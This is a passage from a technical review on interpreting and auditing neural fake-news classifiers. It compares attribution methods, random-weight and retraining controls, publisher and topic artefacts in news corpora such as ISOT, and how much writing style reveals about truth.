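The winner raises the margin by 2.0 if it is added first but by only 0.16 if it is added second, for an average of 1.08. LIME would also divide the credit, in proportions that depend on which copies it makes and how it weights them. Integrated Gradients gives the winner all the credit if the empty text consists of zero embeddings. Shrinking all the embeddings by the same factor never changes which phrase a filter scores highest, so the runner-up gets no credit at any step.

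Jiechieu Kameni and Tsopze compared LIME with a trace-based method on the sentence "any grandmother can make a roasted chicken better than this one", which their network wrongly classified as positive. Both methods ranked the same words highest, but LIME also gave a small weight to "can", which no filter had selected. They treat this difference as an advantage of looking inside the network. But LIME may have detected a real effect, since a filter could have selected "can" in some of the copies LIME made by removing other words.

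### Comparing the methods on fake-news classifiers

Siwek and colleagues compared all three methods on two classifiers trained on ISOT, a convolutional network and a recurrent one. They ranked the words of each article by the size of their scores and replaced the top-ranked ones with padding. They then calculated four measures:

- Completeness is the fall in the probability when all the top-ranked words are removed. Higher is better.
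- Sufficiency is the fall when only the top-ranked words remain. Lower is better.
- The area over the perturbation curve, or AOPC, is the average fall as the words are removed one after another. Higher is better.
- The flip count is the number of top-ranked words that have to be removed to reverse the verdict. Lower is better.

These are the results for the convolutional network:

| Method | Completeness | Sufficiency | AOPC | Flip count | Seconds |
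|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.287 | 0.201 | 0.650 | 4.78 | 0.16 |
| LIME | 0.173 | 0.226 | 0.616 | 4.95 | 0.74 |
| SHAP | 0.127 | 0.399 | 0.528 | 4.93 | 1.25 |

On the convolutional network, Integrated Gradients did best on every measure and was the fastest. On the recurrent network, SHAP did best on all four quality measures, and Integrated Gradients took 24 seconds. Siwek and colleagues call the differences between methods on each network moderate and recommend choosing a method partly by how much computation it needs and how it presents its results.

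The set-up may have favoured Integrated Gradients, because it started from a text made entirely of padding and the tests also removed words by replacing them with padding. A small sample may have hurt SHAP, which used only 100 masked versions of each article, while LIME used about 1,000. But sample size can't be the whole explanation, since SHAP did best on the recurrent network with the same number of versions.

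The values are hard to interpret. If completeness and AOPC remove the same number of words, completeness is the last of the falls that AOPC averages, so it should be the largest. Yet AOPC is more than twice as high as completeness for every method. This may be because the calculations treat the two classes differently. Removing evidence lowers the probability of "true" in an article classified as true but raises it in one classified as fake, so the changes could partly cancel out in an average over both classes. Siwek and colleagues advise using the figures only for relative comparisons, because padding in the middle of a text is unnatural.

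Removing about five words reversed the verdict on articles of up to 750 words. Each filter covers five words, so removing five words can affect at most 25 of the 746 n-grams in a 750-word article. Because this network averages its activations, a few n-grams must have had very large scores, which is expected if some words reveal the source of an ISOT article. In a network with max-pooling, the next-highest-scoring phrases could replace the removed ones, so reversing the verdict might require removing more words.

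### Rewriting the text instead of masking it

A more natural test is to rewrite a passage without the suspected phrase while keeping its meaning. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) uses this method to find shortcuts, surface patterns that a classifier relies on although they have no logical connection to the task. It tests the method mainly on transformers that judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither.

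A language model reads training examples without their labels and proposes patterns, each a short piece of code that returns true or false for any text. One pattern was "the second sentence contains a negation word". A statistical test then keeps only patterns associated with a label in two separate parts of the data. The next step takes examples where the pattern is present but the associated label is wrong, and checks whether the classifier chooses that label more often than it does when the pattern is absent.

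For the patterns that remain, a language model makes the smallest edit that removes the pattern and preserves the relationship between the sentences. Code checks that the pattern is gone, and another language model checks the meaning. UNMASK confirms a pattern if these edits significantly lower the probability of the associated label. In a manual check of 100 accepted edits, 94 had kept the correct label.

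The language model proposed 625 patterns for the sentence-pair task, and the statistical stage selected ten. The edits confirmed nine of the ten for BERT and six for RoBERTa, a related transformer. Removing negation words lowered the probability of "contradiction" by 7.9 percentage points on average. For both classifiers, the edits failed to confirm the pattern most strongly associated with a label in the data. It paired "always", "all" or "every" in the first sentence with "never", "none" or "no" in the second.

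Ravuru and Srivastava conclude that a classifier does not necessarily use a strong association in the data. The principle is sound, but this pattern is a weak example of it. The edits lowered the probability by 7.4 points on average, almost as much as for the negation words. The pattern occurred in only 1% of the contradictions, so there may have been too few examples to confirm the effect.

On film reviews, UNMASK confirmed none of the 13 word patterns it tested, such as the presence of "superb" or "excellent". This suggests only that the classifier didn't depend on those particular words. It may still have used them, because the edits had to preserve the sentiment, so other words could serve as evidence instead.

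This distinction would be useful for news. If a trace highlights "said on Tuesday", an editor or a language model could rewrite the sentence as "told reporters this week" and run the network again. A large change in the margin would show that the network relied on the exact wording. If the margin hardly moved, the saved activations would show whether the new wording had activated the same filter or a runner-up had replaced the original phrase.

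Ravuru and Srivastava did not test news articles or convolutional networks. Their method also can't find biases of topic and style, because these don't fit a simple true-or-false rule about the text. An edit can change other properties of the text, and when several patterns occur together, the edits remove them together, so the measured effect is an upper limit on what each pattern contributes.

### Reading an untrained network

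A phrase can pass all these tests even if its importance doesn't come from training. A network with random weights also computes its verdict from the words, so removing the right ones will change that verdict. Applying the same explanation method to an untrained network shows how much of the trained network's explanation would have appeared without training.

In *On the Lack of Robust Interpretability of Neural Text Classifiers*, Zafar, Donini and colleagues (2021) ran this test on transformers, dropping words in order of importance until the verdict changed. For trained classifiers of financial news headlines, they had to drop 43% to 60% of the words when they followed SHAP's ranking and 68% to 72% when they followed a random one. They then kept each transformer's pretrained layers but replaced the trained layers on top with random ones. Even with this untrained classifier, following SHAP's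 ranking on film-review sentences took only about half as many deletions as following a random one.

This means that a good result on a deletion test is no evidence that the network has learned anything sensible, though SHAP's explanations may still have been faithful to the untrained classifier. Trace-back has the same limitation, because it is just as exact for random filters as for trained ones.

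Descriptions of what a network's parts detect need this control even more. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) compares trained transformers with copies that have randomised weights. It examines sparse autoencoders, extra networks that break down a transformer's internal activations into many features, only a few of them active at a time. A language model read the texts that most strongly activated each feature, described the feature, and was scored on how well it could use that description to recognise which words activated the feature.

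In many settings the scores were similar. The random networks also produced tidy lists of examples. One feature, from a network with random weights but trained embeddings, had "small" as the activating word in all three of its top examples, and the language model described it as detecting adjectives of size. When Heap and colleagues gave each word a new random embedding every time it occurred, the scores fell to about chance. The tidy features therefore depended on each word having a consistent embedding, even if that embedding was random.

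The random networks' features were mostly simpler, often tied to a single word, while trained networks' features became more abstract in later layers. The gap in the scores was also wider for small transformers, and earlier research had distinguished trained from random one-layer transformers quite well. Heap and colleagues claim only that these scores can't prove that sparse autoencoders learn something from trained networks, not that they learn nothing.

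Later studies support this narrower claim. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues kept parts of the autoencoders random and got an interpretability score of 0.87, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones. But *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) found that other scores, based on matching features to labelled concepts in images, fell sharply for untrained and random versions.

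None of these studies examined convolutional filters, but there is good reason to expect tidy phrase lists from random filters too. If a filter's weights are random and independent, its scores for two words in the same slot are correlated. For embeddings of equal length, the correlation equals their cosine similarity, which measures how closely they point in the same direction. If "shocking" and "startling" have a similarity of 0.8, their scores will have a correlation of 0.8 across random filters, so when one is near the top of a list, the other often will be too. Pretrained embeddings already group related words, so a random filter's list will partly reflect that grouping.

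Shared words also make lists look coherent. "Still working perfect" and "still working great" have the same scores in two of their three slots, whatever the filter's weights. A random filter that scores "still working" highly will therefore list several phrases that begin with it.

Marzban and Crick trained a film-review network on top of a random first layer, and it still achieved about half of the fully trained network's gain over chance. This is some evidence that random filters preserve useful information about words.

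Such a control would be easy to run on a news classifier. A researcher could create one random filter for each trained filter, run both sets on the same articles with the same embeddings, and list each filter's top phrases. A reader would then name the patterns in the lists without knowing which filters produced them. If the reader named as many patterns in the random filters' lists, the tidiness of the trained filters' lists would not be evidence that training produced them. The trained filters might still differ from the random ones in purity, meaning how consistently a high activation goes with one verdict.

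### Do the phrases survive retraining?

Training randomly sets the network's starting weights, the order of the examples, and which pooled values dropout removes. Two runs on the same articles can therefore produce networks that are equally accurate but rely on different phrases.

The closest evidence for convolutional text classifiers comes from Madhyastha and Jain (2019), *On Model Stability as a Function of Random Seed*. They trained each network ten times with the same settings but different random numbers. On AG News, a collection of short news texts, accuracy averaged 95.5% and varied by only about 0.2 points between runs. Yet across their experiments, on average 40% to 60% of the most important words differed from run to run. The pattern was similar with three ways of measuring importance, including LIME, and again with 100 runs.

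Their networks combine the filters' outputs through attention instead of max-pooling, so the figure doesn't apply directly to traced phrases. But there is reason to expect something similar with max-pooling, because it keeps only each filter's highest score. If two phrases score 2.5 and 2.3 in one network, a slightly different run could reverse their order, and the trace would list a different phrase even though the margin would hardly change.

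Transformers have the same problem. Zafar and colleagues trained pairs of classifiers that differed only in the starting weights of their top layers, then compared each pair's top 25% of words on texts where both gave the same verdict. They measured overlap as the number of words in both lists divided by the number in at least one, so two random lists would overlap by about 14%.

| Method | Overlap between two trained classifiers | Overlap between a trained and an untrained classifier |
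|---|---|---|
| Simple gradients | 68% | 69% |
| Integrated Gradients | 56% | 50% |
| SHAP | 65% | 29% |

An overlap of 65% means that the lists share nearly four fifths of their words. This is much more than expected by chance, but with the gradient methods, the trained classifier's list overlapped almost as much with an untrained classifier's list as with a second trained classifier's. Only SHAP showed a clear difference between these two comparisons.

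*Explanation sensitivity to the randomness of large language models* (2024) found the same kind of instability in classifiers of journalistic texts. Models with similar accuracy gave different explanations for texts they classified the same way. Explanations based on larger units of text may be more stable. *More Than Words* (2021) scored whole sentences in film reviews and found that two training runs produced the same top quarter of sentences for 53% of the reviews. Sentences were more stable than single words in 8 of 12 comparisons, but an exact match is easier with sentences because a review has few of them.

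Two networks can give an article the same verdict for different reasons, and accurate traces of them should then list different phrases. Zafar and colleagues treat such disagreements as a failure of the explanation methods, which would be too harsh a judgment of trace-back. But a list that correctly describes one network may still be a poor guide to how fake and real articles in the training data differ.

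Madhyastha and Jain changed the training to make the important words more consistent between runs, with little loss of accuracy. After each pass through the data, they replaced the network's weights with their average over all the updates so far and continued training from there. This doesn't make the chosen phrases more meaningful, since a method could pick out a photo credit in every run.

Retraining a one-layer news classifier takes little enough compute to be a routine check. *Sensivity of LLMs' Explanations to the Training Randomness* (2026) trains 200 transformers that differ only in their random numbers, selects those with equivalent accuracy, and compares explanations only for texts on which all the selected models agree. The same design would suit a convolutional network, but the comparison should use each phrase's total contribution, because filter 17 in one run need not match filter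 17 in another. A phrase that contributes strongly in nine of ten runs probably reflects something in the training data, while one that does so in only one run may be an accident of that run.

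## Phrases that give away the publisher or the topic

An artefact is a phrase that has nothing to do with credibility and predicts the label only because of how the dataset was assembled. A network may still rely on it to classify an article. In news corpora, artefacts usually identify an article's publisher or subject. Reading the phrases a network relies on can expose some artefacts, but others are too thinly spread to appear in a list.

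### "This content"

Nearly every *Guardian* article in O'Brien's thesis data ended with the run-together text of the website's sharing buttons, from "Share on FacebookShare on Twitter..." to "Reuse this content". During cleaning, O'Brien deleted every word that was not in an English spelling dictionary. This removed run-together words such as "FacebookShare" but kept the ordinary words around them, so the articles ended in "on on on on on this content".

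This remnant identified real articles almost as well as a label would. It appeared in articles from every section of the *Guardian*, which supplied about 9,000 of the roughly 11,000 real articles, and nobody writes "on on on" in a normal sentence. It also contained several different trigrams, so several filters could each learn a part of it.

The remnant was as common in the test articles as in the training articles, so accuracy did not reveal the problem. It was visible in the filters, many of which detected "this content" in the early trials. Few of the others seemed to detect anything coherent.

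O'Brien also built a web application that highlights an article's most important trigrams and lets the user edit the text. The network classified one *Guardian* article as real with very high confidence, but classified it as fake with very high confidence when only the remnant was deleted. O'Brien then removed the sharing text from the whole dataset and trained a new network, which classified the shortened article correctly using other trigrams. The thesis doesn't report how many other articles' classifications would have flipped, but the number of filters devoted to the remnant suggests this one was not unusual.

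### When a missing phrase decides the verdict

O'Brien attributes the "fake" verdict on the edited article to the absence of "this content". That is almost certainly right, since nothing else had changed. A trace of the edited article could not have shown this, because trace-back lists only phrases in the text.

Suppose one filter responds to the remnant with an activation of 2.5 and has a margin weight of −2.0, and nothing else in the article activates it (all numbers are invented):

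| | With the remnant | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Filter for the remnant | −5.0 | 0 |
| All other phrases | +0.8 | +0.8 |
| Constant | +1.5 | +1.5 |
| Margin | −2.7 | +2.3 |
| Probability of "fake" | 6% | 91% |

A trace of the shortened article would list only the other phrases, and a reader would naturally take them for the reason behind the verdict, even though they contributed exactly the same amount when the network classified the full article as real. The rest of the margin comes from the constant, which is not a phrase. In an actual network, a leaning towards "fake" could also come from filters that respond to phrases found in almost any article. The trace would list those phrases, which would be even more misleading.

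Comparing the article with the average one, as described earlier, does reveal the missing phrase. If 40% of the articles in the dataset contain the remnant and the filter's pooled value is zero in the rest, its average is 1.0. In the shortened article the value is 0, so this filter moves the margin by −2.0 × (0 − 1.0) = +2.0 relative to the average. A program could then look up the filter's top phrases and report that "on this content" is missing. The program needs both kinds of explanation, because the article shows that the filter's value is unusually low, but only the filter's general description shows which phrases would raise it.

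Missing phrases probably matter a great deal in a dataset like this one. O'Brien considered source patterns less of a problem among the fake articles, because 128 filters are too few to learn each of 244 websites separately. But the network can learn to recognise two newspapers and classify everything else as fake, without recognising any of the websites.

### Three rounds of cleaning

O'Brien trained and tested a network after each of three cumulative cleaning steps:

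| Step | Removed from the articles | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Source, author, title and date | (starting point) |
| 2 | Words not in the dictionary, digits and web addresses | Rose overall, but fell for fake articles |
| 3 | The *Guardian*'s sharing text | Fell for both real and fake articles |

The second step, which cut the vocabulary by 75%, was a response to earlier traces in which hashtags such as "NotMyPresident" and names such as "Donald J Trump" had been decisive. O'Brien suggests that accuracy rose because the network then had to rely on more meaningful words. The "this content" case makes this hard to believe, because the network whose classification flipped was the one trained after step 2. The most accurate of the three networks therefore relied heavily on an artefact.

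O'Brien welcomed the loss of accuracy in step 3, since the aim was to make the task harder and the phrases more informative. O'Brien also expected that more filters would contribute to each verdict once the easy cues were gone, and took a rise in the standard deviation of the filters' weights as confirmation. But the standard deviation doesn't measure this. If one of four filters has a weight of 4 and the others have 0, the standard deviation is 1.7. If two have a weight of +1 and two have −1, it is only 1.0, although the work is now evenly shared. A better measure is the effective number of contributing filters:

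$$N = \frac{\left(\sum_j |v_j p_j|\right)^2}{\sum_j (v_j p_j)^2}$$

This is 1 if only one filter contributes and 128 if 128 filters contribute equally. O'Brien also proposes a more practical test, counting how many trigrams a user has to delete before the verdict changes. If deleting one is enough, the network is probably relying on something too specific.

Besides the sharing text, other recurring phrases gave away the publisher. A regular *New York Times* feature opened with "Good morning. Here's what you need to know", followed by other recurring sentences in italics, so O'Brien downloaded the articles again and removed everything in italics. For their later paper, O'Brien and colleagues also removed phrases typical of the fake-news websites, such as "Follow us on" and "TRENDING".

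Subtler traces of the publisher seem to have survived the final cleaning. Among the 20 filters that O'Brien describes after that step, three have "autumn" among their most frequent words, three have "ms", and one has "guardian", which passed the dictionary check because it is an ordinary English word. American writers usually say "fall", and the *New York Times* puts "Ms." before women's surnames. The thesis doesn't show which class these filters favoured, but such words could identify the two newspapers without any boilerplate.

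### Leaving out a topic

Subjects can give away the label too. In the MIT data, articles mentioning "Hillary" or "Wikileaks" were more often fake, and those mentioning "football" were usually real. A network could do well by learning which subjects fake and real articles tend to cover.

To check for this, O'Brien trained a separate network for each of four words ("Trump", "election", "war" and "email"), using only articles that did not contain the word, and tested it on articles that did. "Email" was about three times as frequent in the fake articles as in the real ones, while "election" was almost equally frequent in both. Accuracy fell for all four words but stayed fairly high.

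O'Brien and colleagues repeated the test for "Trump" on their more strictly cleaned data. The network correctly classified 87.7% of the 4,416 articles that mentioned Trump, averaged over five training runs. It had reached 93.5% in the ordinary test, on familiar topics, so its error rate nearly doubled, from 6.5% to 12.3%.

O'Brien and colleagues conclude that the network in the ordinary test had overfitted to topics, meaning that it had learned associations that held only for the subjects in its training data. The amount of training data can't explain the gap, because both tests left about 12,000 articles for training. But articles about Trump may be harder to classify. Few football reports and opera reviews mention him, so the test left out many of the easiest real articles. To measure how much of the gap comes from the unfamiliar topic, we would also need results from a network trained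 on some Trump articles and tested on others.

The result rules out the possibility that the network only learned which phrases about Trump tend to be fake. It is weaker evidence about how the network handles entirely new topics. The training articles came from the same month and still covered the election from other angles, and O'Brien points out that word embeddings may have let the network learn words similar to the excluded one.

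The training and test articles also came from the same publishers, the *Guardian*, the *New York Times* and the same blacklisted websites. A filter that recognises a newspaper by its courtesy titles would work just as well on that newspaper's articles about Trump. The test therefore can't show whether the network had learned the writing style of two newspapers, a question Preslav Nakov raised in MIT News.

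### Leaving out publishers

Answering it requires test articles from publishers the network has never seen. *Hidden Biases in Unreliable News Detection Datasets* (Zhou, Elfardy and colleagues, 2021) reports such a test on a large corpus in which each article has its website's label. RoBERTa's accuracy was 96.9% when the training and test articles came from the same websites and 80.4% when they came from different ones. The 80.4% is an average over five splits of the websites, and individual results ranged from below 60% to above 90%. Websites were easier to classify if they resembled training websites with the same label.

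They then assigned the labels "reliable" and "unreliable" to websites at random and trained RoBERTa again. With random labels, it could succeed only by recognising each website and memorising its label. It still reached 95.0% on new articles from the same websites. Memorising websites is therefore enough to produce nearly all of the original score, though this doesn't prove that RoBERTa used the same strategy with the true labels.

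How well a classifier handles unseen publishers depends heavily on how many publishers are in its training data. Verhoeven and colleagues compared the two kinds of test on 4.2 million articles from 488 publishers, using a score that is 0 for random guessing and 1 for perfect classification. A transformer's score fell by 0.08 when topics were left out of training and by about 0.10 when publishers were left out. But when they trained on only the largest publisher in each reliability category, the gap between familiar and unseen publishers grew to about 0.5. The MIT dataset has many fake-news websites but only two real newspapers, so its real news is close to this worst case.

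Even reliable newspapers in two English-speaking countries can differ too much for a classifier to transfer. In *Do All Good Actors Look The Same?* (2020), a classifier trained with reliable American outlets and tested on reliable British ones was 48.8% accurate, about 42 points lower than when it was tested on new articles from familiar sources. With the countries swapped, its accuracy was 82%. The classifier used measured features of style instead of learned filters, but the result is a good reason to take Nakov's question seriously.

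### An audit of the ISOT corpus

Verma's audit searches a single news corpus, ISOT, in detail for artefacts. ISOT is a natural candidate for an audit because all its real articles come from Reuters, none of its fake ones do, and classifiers routinely score above 0.98 on it. Most of the experiments use linear models and some use DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, but none use a convolutional network.

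Verma first looked for information that reveals the label directly, and found three sources of it:

- Each article has a subject field. Real articles are filed under "politicsNews" or "worldnews", and fake ones under six other headings. A model that saw only this field and none of the text had a perfect F-score of 1.000.
- The word "Reuters" in brackets, usually at the start of the text, appears in 99.2% of real articles and 0.04% of fake ones.
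- The corpus contains 6,251 duplicates, nearly all of them fake articles. With an ordinary random split, 19.4% of the test articles also appeared word for word in the training set.

Researchers can overlook such clues even when looking for them. *FakeSwarm* (2023), an earlier study of the same corpus, removed the Reuters tag but described the subject field as unhelpful for distinguishing the classes.

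Without the subject field, the linear model's F-score was 0.9935. Removing the duplicates and the Reuters tag lowered it to 0.9814. The drop is surprisingly small for two such obvious flaws, so other differences between the classes were enough for a nearly perfect score.

To find out whether those differences came down to a few words, Verma removed the most heavily weighted words from the vocabulary:

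| Words removed | F-score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.981 |
| 10 | 0.976 |
| 100 | 0.960 |
| 1,000 | 0.926 |

The first 20 words removed included "said", "video" and others mentioned earlier, as well as "getty" (from the photo agency Getty Images). Most of these words reflect how Reuters and the websites lay out and credit their articles. Even without the 1,000 strongest words, the score was about the same as for a model given only the headlines (0.927). The remaining signal was also easy to learn, since 543 training articles were enough for a score of 0.933.

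### What happened when the topic or corpus changed

Verma then used the subject field to split the training and test sets by topic. The training set contained Reuters' political news and fake articles from three subject headings, and the test set contained Reuters' world news and fake articles from the other three. The best linear model's F-score fell from 0.991 to 0.807. Much of this fall was due to the class balance, because only 12% of the test articles were fake, compared with 46% in the original test. When Verma restored the original balance, the score rose to 0.943.

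DistilBERT did better than the linear model on familiar topics, with an F-score of 0.999, but much worse on the new ones. On those, it labelled almost everything fake and scored 0.259, or 0.689 with the original balance. It had scored 0.9995 on held-out articles from the training topics, so the usual check during training did not reveal the problem. Verma repeated the experiment with five random seeds and got similar results each time. This is good evidence that a more powerful model can rely more heavily on an artefact, although it comes from one transformer with standard settings.

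Splitting the articles by date instead of topic made almost no difference to either model, presumably because the publishers' habits had changed little over the period. As in the MIT test, Reuters supplied the real articles on both sides of the topic split, so the results probably understate how badly the models would do on articles from other publishers.

Finally, Verma tested the models on LIAR, a collection of short political statements rated by the fact-checking website PolitiFact on a six-step scale from true to "pants on fire". Verma merged the ratings into two classes and used the 1,267 test statements. In random pairs of one false and one true statement, the models gave the false one the higher "fake" score only 54% to 57% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. None of the models was as accurate as always answering "real".

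Verma calls this the decisive test, but truth is unusually hard to judge from the statements in LIAR. They average 18 words, compared with about 415 for ISOT articles. O'Brien's thesis reports that even models trained on LIAR chose the correct one of six ratings only about a quarter of the time. A classifier that can judge full articles to some degree might still fail on such short statements. Verma acknowledges that the test changes the texts' length as well as their source, and recommends repeating it with articles.

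Haroon (2026), in *When Benchmarks Mislead*, did so with a multilingual transformer. After training on ISOT, the model was 50.1% accurate on WELFake, a collection of full articles from several sources. This result agrees with Verma's conclusion but supports it only weakly, because the F-score reported for the same test is too low to be possible at that accuracy.

### Concentrated and diffuse artefacts

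"This content" is a concentrated artefact. A few trigrams carried most of the information, many filters learned them, and anyone who read those filters' phrases could see the problem. The house style that remains in ISOT after cleaning is a diffuse artefact, made up of thousands of small differences in wording, most of which look harmless on their own.

A list of the strongest phrases will usually expose the first kind and miss the second. For example, a network might have 128 filters and a constant of zero. In one article, eight striking phrases contribute 0.4 each, four towards "fake" and four towards "real", so they cancel out. The other 120 filters each contribute −0.02 through unremarkable phrases. These add up to −2.4, which puts the probability of "fake" at only 8%, but a list of the top eight phrases would show evenly balanced evidence.

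Printing the sum of all unlisted contributions would show that the list is missing something important. But neither this sum nor UNMASK, which tests one explicit pattern at a time, would show what the small contributions have in common.

Verma's figures may not apply directly to convolutional networks. The linear model used an average of 190 words and word pairs per article, while a network with max-pooling and 128 filters can use at most 128 phrases. The network's classifications may therefore depend on fewer cues. Siwek and colleagues found that removing about five words was usually enough to reverse a convolutional network's classification of an ISOT article, although that network averaged its activations instead of max-pooling them.

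These results are compatible with Verma's, because masking words in an article tests what a trained network depends on, while removing words from the whole corpus tests what else a network could have learned. A network can depend on five words in an article even if the corpus contains thousands of substitutes. In that case, removing the phrases it relies on most and retraining it will produce a new list, perhaps of phrases that look more reasonable, without making the network any better at judging credibility.

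A researcher can test for this by repeating O'Brien's third step many times, each time training the network, tracing its strongest phrases, and deleting them from every article. If accuracy collapses after a round or two, the signal was concentrated in a few phrases, but if it declines as slowly as in Verma's experiment, the signal is spread across too many phrases for a list of ten or twenty to describe adequately.

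But a diffuse signal isn't necessarily an artefact. The MIT network still classified 93.5% of articles correctly after O'Brien and colleagues removed the obvious source traces. Careful reporting and the *Guardian*'s house style could each affect an article's wording in thousands of small ways. While all the real articles come from two newspapers, we can't tell from the phrases alone which influence the network has learned to detect. Verma suggests building corpora in which the same publisher supplies both true and false articles, for example by collecting a newspaper's retracted stories along with its sound ones.

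## What writing style can show about truth

Suppose someone trained a network on the kind of corpus Verma suggests, in which every publisher supplies both true and false articles, and the network's filters detected only style. A phrase such as "the shocking truth" would then be evidence of how an article is written, but it would be evidence against the article's claims only if false articles differ in style from true ones.

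### Style as a reason to check an article first

Accurate and inaccurate news probably differ somewhat in style on average, because a publisher that wants to provoke its readers and has no one checking facts tends to use more loaded language and make more errors.

Potthast, Kiesel and colleagues (2018), in *A Stylometric Inquiry into Hyperpartisan and Fake News*, could test what writing style shows about truth because BuzzFeed journalists had fact-checked every article in their corpus. Over seven working days in September 2016, three mainstream publishers and six "hyperpartisan" (extremely one-sided) ones published the 1,627 articles. The journalists rated 299 articles mostly false or a mixture of true and false, and 97% of these were hyperpartisan.

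Potthast and colleagues classified articles by features of style, such as function words, parts of speech, readability and the share of quoted words. They tested the classifiers only on publishers absent from the training data. According to the study's 2017 preprint, one classifier recognised 89% of the hyperpartisan articles but also flagged 38% of the mainstream ones as hyperpartisan. A second classifier, meant to separate fake from real articles among the hyperpartisan ones, was 55% accurate, while calling every article real would have been 61% accurate.

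Style therefore helped identify the kind of publisher but not which of its articles were false. Identifying the kind of publisher could still save a fact-checker some work. If the classifier's mistakes were spread evenly over true and false articles, about 27% of the flagged articles in this corpus would be fake, compared with 6% of the rest. A fact-checker who read only the flagged articles, 62% of the total, would find 88% of the fakes.

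*Truth of Varying Shades* (Rashkin, Choi and colleagues, 2017) compared trusted news with satire, hoaxes and propaganda from seven unreliable websites. The unreliable articles used second-person pronouns 6.7 times as often and superlatives 1.2 times as often, while trusted news used more numbers. Propaganda used second-person pronouns the most, but several other large differences, including the one for swear words, were largest in satire, which is not meant to deceive.

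Hedging words were 1.2 times as frequent in the unreliable articles, the opposite of the contrast O'Brien described. Both patterns are plausible because hedging can keep a careful reporter from overstating the evidence or let a careless one avoid providing any. A filter for "possibly" detects the word in both cases.

Rashkin and colleagues also trained a classifier on n-grams of up to three words to sort articles into the four types. Its F-score was 0.91 on familiar sources and 0.65 on new ones, where random guessing scored 0.26. Their best models scored only 0.56 at telling true from false in single statements rated by PolitiFact, compared with 0.39 for always choosing the more common class.

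Verification tools still use signals of this kind. *A Browser-based Open Source Assistant for Multimodal Content Verification* (Milner, Foster and colleagues, 2026) describes part of a browser plugin with more than 140,000 users. This part marks subjective sentences and persuasion techniques, and estimates whether a text is objective reporting, opinion or satire. Its classifiers vary widely in quality, with an F-score of 0.78 for subjectivity in English and an average of 0.24 across 23 persuasion techniques. The tool shows these signals next to matching fact-checks and warnings about unreliable websites, and does not combine them into a "fake" or "real" verdict. This is a sensible use of style, because a journalist can look into a marked sentence without treating the mark as proof of whether the text is true.

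### Changing one name

O'Brien's thesis concedes that replacing one person's name with another's can make an article fake. Take the invented sentence "Officials said on Monday that Rivera signed the order", and suppose it is true. Replacing "Rivera" with "Keller" makes it false. The table shows how a trigram filter for reported speech might score both versions (the numbers are invented too):

| Trigram with "Rivera" | Activation | Trigram with "Keller" | Activation |
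|---|---|---|---|
| officials said on | 1.4 | officials said on | 1.4 |
| said on Monday | **2.6** | said on Monday | **2.6** |
| on Monday that | 0.5 | on Monday that | 0.5 |
| Monday that Rivera | 0.3 | Monday that Keller | 0.2 |
| that Rivera signed | 0.1 | that Keller signed | 0.3 |
| Rivera signed the | −0.4 | Keller signed the | −0.1 |
| signed the order | 0.2 | signed the order | 0.2 |

The pooled value is 2.6 in both versions, so the filter contributes the same amount to the margin. In a 750-word article that mentions the name once, the swap leaves 745 of the 748 trigrams unchanged.

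Another filter might respond to the names themselves. But a name's slot score is the same whatever words surround it, so the score can't reflect what the sentence says about that person. Suppose Rivera signed an order and Keller opposed it. Changing "Rivera signed the" to "Keller signed the" makes a true statement false, and changing "Rivera opposed the" to "Keller opposed the" makes a false statement true. Both changes move the filter's activation by the same amount in the same direction. The activation can reflect that Keller's name was more common in fake training articles, but this has no bearing on who signed the order.

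A network could memorise a particular falsehood. If many fake articles repeated the same claim, training might produce a filter whose large negative bias makes it respond to "Keller signed the" and almost nothing else. This filter would detect the claim rather than a style of writing, so it would not help the network recognise false stories that make other claims.

O'Brien accepted this limit and tried to remove proper names from the data, because the aim was to learn how fake news is delivered, not which facts are wrong. Once the names are removed, the two versions of the sentence are identical, so no classifier could label them differently. O'Brien therefore proposed using the network to alert readers to articles that need extra scrutiny, and having readers look up other reports themselves.

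Attackers can also exploit this weakness. *Adversarial Style Augmentation via Large Language Model for Robust Fake News Detection* (2024) describes earlier attacks that rearranged subjects and objects, or causes and effects, while keeping the textual features that detectors use.

### Who wrote a text and whether it is true

A liar's style may differ from an honest writer's, but a language model can write true and false sentences in the same style. Schuster, Shah and colleagues (2019) used this in *The Limitations of Stylometry for Detecting Machine-Generated Fake News* to separate the question of who wrote a text from whether it is true.

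Researchers took news articles from CNN that came with questions about their content and had a language model called Grover answer each question. They discarded the 29% of answers that made no sense and labelled the rest true or false. They also removed from each article the sentence that gave the answer. Every article then ended with a machine-written answer, and a detector built on Grover had to tell the true answers from the false ones.

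For a second test, they changed *New York Times* articles by deleting some negations and adding equally many elsewhere. They also ran tests of authorship, in which the detector had to recognise machine-written text:

| Task | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| **Truth:** true or false machine-written answer | 71% |
| **Truth:** original article or one with two changed negations | 53% |
| **Truth:** original article or one with ten changed negations | 65% |
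| **Authorship:** human-written or machine-written answer | 83% |
| **Authorship:** human-written article or one with about 1% machine-written text | 95% |

The fairest comparison is between 71% and 83%, because both tasks use answers to questions about CNN articles. The 12-point gap is moderate, but part of the 71% came from length, since a longer answer has more chances to contain an error. A classifier given only the length reached 56%, and the detector's accuracy fell to 62% on answers of up to ten words.

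The results for negations may be slightly too pessimistic. Schuster and colleagues found that the added negation had altered the meaning in only 60% of the changed articles that people had mistaken for originals. Some of the "fake" articles may therefore have contained no falsehood.

Two volunteers also judged about 100 of the answers. One had only the article and reached an F-score of 0.68, close to the detector's 0.71. The other could consult outside sources and reached 0.84. One person in each condition is very little evidence, but the result is what we would expect if the detector falls short because it lacks information about the world.

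Authorship becomes a worse guide to truth as more honest writers use language models. *Fake News Detection After LLM Laundering* (2025) cites an earlier finding that fake-news detectors often classify human-written fake news as real but are more likely to label machine-written text as fake.

### When style and truth point in opposite directions

Schuster and colleagues kept the style constant and varied the truth. In *Truth over Tricks*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2025) made style predict the label during training and then reversed the connection in the test. For example, they used a language model to rewrite the fake training texts in a negative tone and the real ones in a positive tone, then swapped the tones for the test. A detector that judged only the tone would get every test answer wrong, while one that judged only the content would do as well as before.

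They tested seven detectors on 16 datasets. Two were language models, Mistral and Llama 3, which received instructions but no training on the task. The other five were trained classifiers, one using BERT, one using the similar transformer DeBERTa, and three designed to resist bias. None was a convolutional network. These are the ranges of average accuracy:

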